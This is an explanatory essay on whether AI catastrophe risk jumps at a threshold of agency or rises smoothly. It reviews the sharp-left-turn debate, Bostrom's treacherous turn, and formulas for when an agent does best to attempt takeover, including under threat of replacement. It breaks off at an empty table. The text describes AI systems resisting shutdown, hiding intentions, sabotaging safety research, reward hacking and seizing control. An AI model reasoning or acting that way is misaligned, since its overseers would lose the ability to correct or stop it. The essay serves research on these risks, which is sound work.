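# Does AI catastrophe risk begin at a threshold of agency or grow smoothly with it?

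## Where a threshold could lie

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing code or operating software, with little supervision. Some researchers fear that an advanced agent could cause a catastrophe, for instance by preventing humans from correcting it, but they disagree about how that risk grows. On the threshold view, the risk is near zero until a system reasons strategically about how to reach its goals, and high from then on. On the continuous view, the risk rises gradually as systems become more agentic and never changes in kind. Which view is right affects how much researchers can learn from the failures of present systems. Small failures today are weak versions of large ones later if the risk grows gradually, but they may reveal little about what comes later if it begins at a threshold.

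### Agency, capability and propensity

Agency, or goal-directedness, is the degree to which a system selects actions because they lead to an outcome, and adjusts them when conditions change. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal". A thermostat has a little agency, since it switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and runs it for longer if someone opens a window. A chess program has more, since it compares thousands of possible continuations, picks the move that leads to the best one, and changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected. A person planning a career has a great deal. She takes an evening course to get a certificate, which she needs for a job that would let her move to another city, and if the college closes she finds another route.

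*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies the idea. A system is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that assuming it is optimising for that outcome predicts its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain the measure with a mouse in a maze with cheese. The score is lowest if the mouse turns at random and highest if it always takes the single best turn.

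Other researchers prefer a list of traits to a single score. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) names four: how much the operator leaves unspecified, how directly the system's actions affect the world, how much it acts as if built for a particular objective, and how far ahead it plans. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead lists preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, and treats all three as separate from intelligence.

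Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. For example, a bookkeeper may have every skill needed to embezzle but never do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one philosophical definition of capability, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

Capability and propensity also behave differently when measured. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which more capability always raises the chance of success on a task, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both do worse than they could,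 even though both can do the arithmetic. Capability and propensity both matter for catastrophic risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessments of which control-undermining capabilities AI systems have, and of how often and why the systems use them.

Consequentialist reasoning is one way to pursue a goal. It involves predicting the consequences of different plans and choosing among the plans by comparing those consequences with the goal. The thermostat doesn't do this, since it doesn't predict what the heating will do. The chess program does it only for moves on the board, while the career planner does it across all areas of life. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this ability to plan across domains as a critical part of human intelligence. Its example is someone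 who chooses a chess move to win a game, and so win a tournament, and then uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

Some systems produce the same behaviour without predicting consequences. A program that has learned the video game Pong may only repeat moves that won before. Natural selection produced spiders' webs that catch prey, though it has no model of prey. The difference becomes visible when the environment changes. Natural selection did not respond when humans began to use birth control, whereas a planner whose goal was reproduction would have reacted at once. So an observer who sees a system only in familiar conditions may be unable to tell whether it reasons about consequences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to place the threshold at that kind of reasoning.

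### Reasoning, decisions and consequences

People who speak of "a threshold" can mean quite different events.

The threshold could lie in reasoning, at the point where systems gain a kind of thinking that earlier ones lacked. Arbital calls consequentialism a "key threshold" for several safety problems, because strategies such as resisting shutdown or deceiving programmers come from some degree of it combined with some grasp of the relevant domain. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes a more exact description by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He describes dangerous systems as having "agentic planning", meaning that they make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and "strategic awareness", meaning that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over humans. The researcher Nate Soares expects an abrupt change of this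 general kind, which he calls the sharp left turn.

Behavior can change abruptly even when circumstances change gradually and the reasoning behind it stays the same. An employee who dislikes his job and saves the same sum every month might follow instructions for three years, then resign in the week when his savings will cover the move. An AI system could in principle switch from complying to resisting in the same way, once resistance had become likely enough to succeed.

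Third, the threshold could lie in the consequences of a system's actions rather than in the system itself. When an agent deletes a folder by mistake, the result is a nuisance if a backup exists and a permanent loss if none does, though the command is the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and bases its classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That difference depends on what people can still do afterwards, not on how the system reasoned.

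Strategic awareness, resistance and loss of control can each occur without the others. A system might acquire strategic awareness and still comply, because its propensities give it no reason to resist. An agent might resist and fail, and its operators might then shut it down. People could also lose control without any resistance from AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both scenarios in which people passively cede control and scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine it. Evidence for one of the three is therefore not in itself evidence for the other two. The strong form of the threshold view requires them to occur close together, so that strategic awareness soon leads to resistance and the first serious resistance ends human control.

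### Continuous, slow and predictable

On the threshold view, the risk of catastrophe stays near zero until agency reaches a certain level, then jumps and stays near its maximum. On the simplest continuous view, risk is proportional to agency, so a system with half the agency carries half the risk. An S-curve falls between these views, with risk barely rising at first, climbing steeply through a middle range of agency, and then levelling off.

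The S-curve has a standard formula, the logistic function, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for the chance that a system of capability θ passes a test item of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose risk P rises with agency θ along the logistic curve P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − θ₀))), where θ₀ is the midpoint, at which risk is 50%, and a sets the steepness. Risk climbs from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/a units of agency, and as a grows without limit the curve becomes a step. With a = 1, a system one unit below the midpoint already carries a 27% risk, which a tester would easily notice. With a = 10, a system at the same distance carries a risk of about 1 in 22,000, so a tester would see almost nothing until shortly before the climb, even though the curve is still smooth. Much of the disagreement between the two views can be stated as a disagreement about the size of a.

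"Continuous" here describes how risk changes with agency, not with time. A continuous rise in risk can still happen quickly, since developers could cross the steep part of the curve in a month. It can also be hard to predict if nobody knows how steep the curve is, whereas an abrupt change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It*, uses nuclear fission to show how a smooth change can cross a threshold. As uranium is added to a pile, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces rises smoothly. The reaction dies out if that average is just below one and runs away if it is just above, though the neutrons themselves are no different. The page's second example is human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the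 size of chimpanzee brains and have similar gross anatomy, but only humans have been to the moon. This example is weaker because, as the page acknowledges, nobody knows which change in the human line made the difference. The page also says that Soares and Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe does not depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI systems keep improving at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, so showing that risk grows smoothly would not by itself show that it is low.

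Success on a long plan can rise steeply even when reliability on each step improves smoothly. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole plan. The plan then succeeds with probability p^20, which is 12% at p = 0.90, 36% at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves with each generation of systems, the plan's success rate over five generations is 1%, 12%, 36%, 60%, and 78%. These rates follow an S-curve even though no generation gained a new ability.

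*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a plan can be before its chance of success falls to one half. If p is the chance of success at each step, that length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. The paper presents this as an illustration and states its simplifying assumptions that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that mistakes are not corrected.

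Real systems depart from both. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple running sum to keep and supplied the plan. Even the best performer in one set of tests was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Planting errors in the record of earlier turns made later errors more likely, except in models that reasoned before answering. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

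Analysts disagree about whether agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Some conclude from success rates on tasks of different lengths that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that such data cannot settle the question, because the average rate would appear to fall even if every task had its own constant rate. Agents would fail at the hard tasks early, so the attempts still running would mostly be at easy ones.

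*When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) notes that real agents sometimes repair their errors, which has the opposite effect. An agent that repairs half of its errors at p = 0.90 does as well on the 20-step plan as one at 0.95 that repairs none, and with very good recovery the steep stretch would lie at much lower values of p. The percentages in the example are therefore not forecasts for any actual agent, but they show that a sudden rise in what agents accomplish is, on its own, poor evidence of a sudden change in how they think.

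### Is agency one thing?

A threshold in reasoning requires a definite category on the other side. Philosophers call a category a natural kind when its boundary does not depend on who is classifying. Gold is a natural kind because an atom either has 79 protons or does not. "Shrub" is a convenient label, since there is no fact about exactly where shrubs end and trees begin. Researchers disagree about whether agency is more like gold or more like "shrub".

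In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) look for the boundary of agency in how a system processes information. They sort systems into three classes. Systems in the first class map inputs directly to outputs, with no memory. Those in the second have internal states, so past inputs matter, but they follow fixed rules. In the third, the system's own activity changes the rules, and they argue that genuine agency arises only there. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it only reacts. The sorting is not entirely clean, since the paper puts on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or fully off, in the second. The condition is also necessary for agency but not sufficient, and a system can meet it without being able to make long-term plans, so catastrophic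 risk need not begin at this boundary even if the boundary is real.

Abel and colleagues argue that any boundary between agents and non-agents depends on the observer. To call something an agent, an observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Each choice could reasonably be made differently. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system.

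Rajcic and Søgaard side with the sceptics on measurement. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does exactly as well as an optimal one, so the score is meaningless without further conditions. Walden (2018) takes a middle position in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, which compares agency with art and treats it as an "essentially contested kind". People keep arguing about the nature of such a kind, but that does not show there is nothing to argue about.

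If agency is a label for many traits that come in degrees, the threshold view becomes harder to state. Persistence, independence and long-range planning may improve at different times and speeds, so whether a total score jumps or rises smoothly could depend on how someone chose to weigh them. A defender of the threshold view can instead name a specific ability, as Carlsmith does with strategic awareness, but then has to say how accurate a system's model of power must be before it counts, and why the danger should start there and not a little earlier. The other two possible thresholds avoid most of this difficulty, because observers can establish whether a system kept running after an instruction to stop, and whether people regained control of it, without first agreeing on what an agent is.

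## The argument that strategic reasoning brings a sudden change

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has made the best-known case for a threshold in reasoning. Soares set it out in 2022 in an essay called *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that an AI system will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, mostly without specific training in them. He also expects its alignment, which is the match between its goals and the ones its designers intended, to fail at the same point. The argument behind this "sharp left turn" has four steps:

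1. General problem-solving is one compact skill that works across domains.
2. If developers keep making AI systems more capable, training will find that skill at some point.
3. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward the ones its designers intended.
4. Safeguards that worked on earlier systems will therefore fail once a system has the skill.

Soares compares general problem-solving to arithmetic. A child who learns to add apples can also add coins, because the same rules apply to both. He argues that many different training tasks similarly teach an AI system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He calls good capabilities an "attractor well" because training can start from very different places and still reach them. He uses the same idea to explain how natural selection, which has no foresight, produced general intelligence in humans.

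On this account, the goal is a "free parameter" of the skill. A delivery driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is open will lose time wherever he is going, so experience corrects the mistake. But he can't learn from the roads that he has the wrong address. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a 2025 review of the main arguments by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes a similar point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI. Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, but not at goals that match the intended ones only in the cases that training covers.

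Training shapes goals only through behaviour, and two different goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well as the chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The last step also needs a reason for a capable system to work around its safeguards. Soares's reason is that a system can achieve very little after a shutdown, whatever its goal. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The company teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities begin to generalise.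 What it learned about thinking accurately still applies in new domains, but it stops accepting shutdown because it can now work out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal.

The essay says little about how this would happen inside a neural network. A later review of it, *Sharp Left Turn*, suggests one mechanism. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of habits that together roughly serve some goal. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so if a single coherent planner scores higher than the collection, training would favour the planner even if its goal is somewhat different. This is a sketch, and the reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well. Soares also acknowledges gaps in his case, and says at one point that he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it.

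### Which parts have to be sudden

In August 2022 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna and colleagues split the scenario into three claims. The first is that a system's capabilities will generalise far, to domains it wasn't trained for. The second is that alignment techniques that worked earlier will fail during this transition, so people would need a different kind. The third is that humans will be unable to intervene, because they either don't notice the change in time or can't fix the alignment fast enough once they do.

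Krakovna and colleagues treat a sudden change as possible but not necessary for disaster. Capabilities might generalise in a jump or continuously, and across all domains at once or one at a time. Even a slow transition could end in disaster if existing alignment techniques stopped working and nobody found new ones. A jump would mainly make it harder for people to react.

They suggest that a jump could come from a bottleneck, where a system improves steadily at many skills but lacks one that would make the others much more useful. For example, a system might know a lot about computer security and human psychology without understanding that it is an AI in training. Once it understood that, it could apply everything it had learned over years of gradual improvement to its own situation, and what it could do would change abruptly.

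The scenario needs all three claims, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives the first claim a 70% probability, and each later claim 70% if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole scenario only about 34%. As noted above, Soares's later case for catastrophe does not depend on a threshold. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares co-wrote, also leaves a sudden change out of its key points.

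### The analogy with human evolution

Soares's main example of a sharp left turn is the human species. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives. The apes couldn't reason about fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about it, but they still eat and have sex for the old reasons, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile their abilities spread far beyond anything natural selection had favoured, and they reached the moon without ever having been selected for skill at rocket engineering.

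The analogy supports two separate claims, that abilities jumped and that goals did not follow. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected both in 2023.

Pope attributes the jump to culture. Most animals' learning is almost entirely lost when they die, so a species improves only as fast as its genes change. Humans pass on part of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up suddenly once humans could pass on more of what they learned.

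AI training has no such block to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, which learns from a vast amount of human writing from the start. They don't run billions of learning steps, throw away the result, and then make one small change to the design. Pope concludes that there is no untapped source of learning for a future system to start using.

As for goals, Pope argues that an ancient human and a modern one are more like two separate training runs than like one model before and after its release, because a person born today learns from childhood in the modern world, with its ice cream and contraception. Pope therefore does not count humans as a case of a system that learned in one setting and then misbehaved in another.

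How badly human goals failed by the standard of fitness is also debatable. Byrnes reports that several writers consider the outcome fairly good, since humans have not died out and most still want children. But birth rates in most countries are well below the 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population stable, and few people would pay to become sperm donors.

Pope's reply removes one reason to expect a jump, but it does not show that there won't be one. He says AI progress could still accelerate sharply if AI systems took over AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. He expects both changes to be less abrupt than the human case and thinks researchers can study them in advance by experimenting on current systems.

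### Learning alone or under supervision

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's account of culture covers the sharing. Language models are good at that too, but Byrnes argued in January 2025 that no public model could do all three to any significant degree. A model might notice during a conversation that an idea makes no sense, but this would not permanently change its knowledge, whereas a person would remember the correction and a new edition of a textbook would include it.

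His example of the full process is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information, because they can judge whether an idea is coherent. AI systems can do something similar by proposing proofs and learning from the ones that pass Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. There is no such program for law, military strategy or running a company.

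By this standard, an AI that proves a famous theorem in Lean has not shown that it can make progress without an outside check on its work. It does show some judgement of its own, because a random search would never find a long proof.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a dislike of pain, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives. She tests a few groups in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, the drives still work as designed, but people satisfy them with video games and ice cream, and take drugs to suppress the ones they dislike. The story is closer to AI development than evolution is, because Ev chooses the drives deliberately, as a programmer might. Her tests failed to predict the result because the humans themselves later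 invented options that the test environment did not contain.

Some researchers hold the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Byrnes, for instance, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. If people can teach an AI preferences about outcomes, they can teach it preferences about outcomes that neither they nor the AI can bring about yet.

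Byrnes thinks that which side is right depends largely on how closely people supervise the AI. If humans take part in each round of discovery, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears. Ev was away for 100,000 years, but nobody needs to leave an AI alone that long. If an AI works and learns by itself for long periods, though, it will meet options that its designers never considered, and its original training may not settle how it responds. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects companies to want systems that can work things out for themselves.

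This makes the supposed threshold depend partly on how people use the AI. A company could check the same system at any interval from ten minutes to a month, so the danger might grow smoothly with the length of the interval. Byrnes guesses that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

In a later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes explains why the good behaviour of language models does not reassure him. He thinks an AI can achieve impressive things in only two practical ways, by imitating skilled humans or by searching for the actions that best fulfil its goals. He believes language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and so pick up ordinary human restraint as well. A system that relied on search would tend to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks superintelligence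 requires this kind of search, so he treats today's language models as no evidence either way about how a superintelligence would behave.

The argument depends heavily on imitation explaining what current models can do. One reader replied to the essay that a growing share of these models' training is reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of teaching a model to copy human text. If that training has already produced a good deal of goal-directed search, the behaviour of current models is better evidence about the danger than Byrnes allows.

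### How much goal-directedness, and how much power

AI systems may become more goal-directed without becoming goal-directed enough to be dangerous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that several pressures push systems toward goal-directedness. Companies will pay for systems that can take an objective and work out the steps, training may produce such systems by accident, and an agent with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent. But each pressure has a limited strength, and a disaster requires some minimum amount of goal-directedness. Nobody has measured how strong the pressures are or how much goal-directedness a disaster requires, so listing the pressures does not show that they will push any system to that minimum.

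Grace describes a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, towards the other, a system so devoted to keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit that it would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire. Much useful work needs only a system somewhere in the middle. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules and tidies reliably without searching for new ways to do it. Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unexpected ways.

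An agent that wants to be consistent can also fail to become so. Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

A defender of the threshold view can answer that the milder systems won't matter, because a single system above the threshold could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But a careful forecaster who doesn't know where the threshold is would still estimate that risk rises smoothly with goal-directedness, even if every actual system were either harmless or deadly. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 on some scale of goal-directedness. Then a system at 30 has a 30% chance of having passed it, and a system at 40 has a 40%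 chance.

The philosopher Thorstad makes a similar point about the desire for power. Arguments for catastrophe often start from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal, but this does not show that many agents will seek power, let alone so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

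Misalignment comes in degrees too. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so much that it outweighed the loss. Thorstad argues that known failures fall far short of this. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them.

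He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's account of what it would do may not match its behaviour. Soares had also written in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence of how hard alignment is.

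Thorstad's paper discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that many people cite as proof that AI systems will seek power. The theorem counts reward functions, which assign a value to each state an agent could be in. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on to one of nine other end states, and only its final state matters. If we consider every way of assigning ten different values to these ten states, shutdown gets the highest value in 10% of them, so the agent does best by avoiding shutdown in the other 90%. In general, options that keep more possibilities open are best under more reward functions.

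Thorstad doubts that such counts predict behaviour. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with 100 harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. In 100 of 109 cases, or about 92%, the best state is now harmless. If the count predicted what agents do, the designer could make them safe this way. But if a clever agent would treat the 100 states as one, the original count wasn't a good guide either.

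He adds that agents do not get their values at random. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of terrible options doesn't make him likely to choose one. His upbringing gave him decent values, and even imperfect training may do the same for an AI. The theorem also defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so seeking power in this sense is compatible with wanting to help people.

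Byrnes would dispute the comparison with people. He thinks evolution gave humans social instincts that make them less ruthless, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a goal-seeking AI. Thorstad shows that two common arguments do not establish their conclusion, but it could still be true.

### What would count against each premise

General problem-solving would look less like one compact skill if AI systems needed new training data for every field they entered. Pope thinks human abilities grew in much this way, as science widened the range of things people could learn from. Agents in 2026 can write code, look things up and operate software for hours using one underlying model, which suggests these skills have something in common. But their training covers a huge range of human activity, so their breadth does not show how well they would do outside that range.

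Byrnes proposed a thought experiment that would separate the two explanations. People seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, leave them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and then check whether they have invented new sciences. He predicts that present models could not invent any. Nobody can run the full experiment, but researchers could put a group of agents in an artificial world with unfamiliar laws and check whether the agents were still making discoveries after a month.

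The prediction that training will find this skill is harder to test, because it has no date. Soares says that reaching superintelligence without a sharp left turn would obviously change his mind, but that this evidence would come too late to be useful. He might also change his mind if systems passed certain levels of capability without a turn, but he could not say which levels. Agents that now do long, difficult tasks look like the kind of evidence he meant. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) contacted Byrnes after finding that a coding agent had become surprisingly capable and was still friendly and easy to correct.

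In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still holds that the learning algorithm in the human brain is different from language models and more powerful. If he is right, the sudden change is still to come, and today's agents provide little evidence about it. But each generation of capable agents that arrives without such a change should lower confidence that it is close, unless those who expect it can say in advance which abilities will cause it.

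The claim that nothing pulls goals toward the intended ones would be weaker if more capable models reliably became better aligned without extra effort. Current evidence is mixed. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested 14 models on a shopping task that all of them could do well, and found that their ability to identify what the user wanted varied almost threefold. So competence at a task does not by itself produce alignment with the user. It also found that models that identified the right task in one domain tended to do so in others, which suggests that alignment can generalise as well.

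According to *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), models retain their competence on unfamiliar inputs better than their alignment. Soares predicted a gap in this direction, but in existing models it appears as a higher failure rate rather than a collapse.

Finally, safeguards might keep working as systems improve. Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair, though he called for experiments to check. Current models provide some evidence for his view. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most of today's language models are "pretty well aligned", although he remains very worried about later ones.

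Agents also fail in ways that their developers did not intend. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. These partial failures fit the continuous view well, but they don't refute Soares, who expects the sudden change to come later. He also predicted that AI systems would score better and better on alignment measures before the change, so good behaviour isn't evidence against him either. A clearer test would need a system that understood its own situation and had a real opportunity to escape correction. If the safeguards held in that test, they would have survived the change that Soares expects to break them.

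AI systems that rarely fail may still be unsafe. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) is about 90% confident that present AI systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, Subramani gives about an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence. Subramani still believes bad behaviour on the few remaining inputs could leave a risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

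In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same distinction, that an AI with alien motivations can still be safe if it follows instructions on the inputs that matter. Safeguards would then have to hold in situations where the AI had a realistic chance of taking control, but they would not have to give it the right goals in every respect.

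## Takeover decisions by agents whose capability grows smoothly

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known account of how an AI could switch suddenly from complying to resisting while its abilities grow smoothly. In the story, AI systems first cause accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic. As engineers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sealed environment. It becomes more cooperative as its intelligence grows, but turns against them after they release it.

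Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak because a rebellion would fail, then rebels once it is strong enough to win. Its goal is the same throughout, so a long record of good behaviour may show only that the AI is still weak.

Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no waiting. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money, because it knows no better way. Then it realizes that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. This case resembles Soares's sharp left turn because the AI has to think of something new, whereas an AI that is waiting to act needs only a better chance of success.

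### When an attempt pays

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at W, a failed one at F and compliance at C, and its chance of success is p. On average, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F. The agent does best to attempt takeover when this is more than C, which happens when

p > (C − F) / (W − F)

With W = 100, F = 0 and C = 60, the threshold is 0.6. At a 0.55 chance of success, an attempt is worth 55, so the agent complies. At 0.65, it is worth 65, so the agent attempts takeover. Someone who watched only the agent's actions would see full compliance as its chances rose from 0.3 to 0.55, then a takeover attempt after a small further increase.

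Some agents have no such threshold. If an agent values takeover at 40 and compliance at 60, the formula gives 1.5, and no chance of success can be that high. This is true of an aligned agent, or of one that has little use for power.

The value of failure matters a lot when the outcome is in doubt and very little when success is nearly certain. If F is −200 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 0.87, so an agent with a 0.8 chance of success no longer attempts a takeover, but one with a 0.95 chance still does. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic case for catastrophe relies heavily on AI systems that could take over very easily. If an AI might well fail, its other motives matter much more, including any reluctance to lie or to harm people along the way.

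C also includes the value of trying later. Suppose the agent expects an 80% chance of success next year and a 75% chance of still being in use by then. Waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 = 60, which is the value of C in the example, so this agent complies today only because it plans to rebel next year.

The value of compliance can also depend on the risk of shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a fixed reward at each step, may be shut down at any step, and can end that risk permanently by confronting its operators. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and the agent values a reward one step later at 99% of the same reward now. If the reward is one unit, complying is worth about 50 units and confronting is worth 99 minus any penalty for doing so, so the agent confronts if the penalty is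 below about 49. An agent that values the next step's reward at only 90% gets about 9.2 units from complying and 9 from confronting, so it complies even if there is no penalty. With no penalty, the agent switches from complying to confronting at about 91%, so a small increase in patience can also cause a jump in behavior.

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure led to shutdown, the patient agent would need about a 51% chance of success to try it, even if trying had no other downside.

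### Attempts under threat of replacement

AI companies replace their models often. Suppose the agent in the example learns that a successor is due soon, and its chance of still being in use next year falls from 75% to 25%. C then falls from 60 to 20, and the threshold falls to 0.2. An agent with a 0.3 chance of success now does best to attempt takeover, even though its abilities haven't changed.

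Rivals can also lead an AI to rebel early. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build misaligned systems of modest ability. Each system reasons that a stronger one may act first, so it rebels despite poor odds because waiting would make them worse. Such attempts would alert people to the danger, but they could also do enormous harm. Sotala discusses systems that are too weak to take over the world but could still kill ten million people or more.

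Expecting to be replaced doesn't always make an agent less willing to comply. Bostrom points out that an AI may not mind its own termination if it expects the programmers to give the next system similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose to teach the engineers a false lesson that makes them trust its successor more. If our agent thought there was a 50% chance that its successor would share its goals and take over, complying would be worth 50 to it even if it was certain to be switched off.

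*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives reasons to doubt that successors would share an early AI's goals. Developers could deliberately vary the training data between generations, and some AIs might care only about themselves. But the paper also illustrates why a threatened AI might still not attempt takeover. In its fictional example, set in 2028, a misaligned model finds several security holes in its data centre, but none offers a good enough route to power. It quietly sabotages some safety research and never attempts takeover. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over. An agent with a 1% chance of success would comply even at a threshold of 0.2, so pressure from successors leads only systems that already have a fair chance to attempt takeover early.

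### Many agents or many copies

A jump in each agent's behaviour need not produce a jump in the total number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 agents decide independently, and their thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The table compares them with 1,000 copies of a single agent whose threshold is 0.6.

| Chance of success | Independent agents that act | Copies that act |
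|---|---|---|
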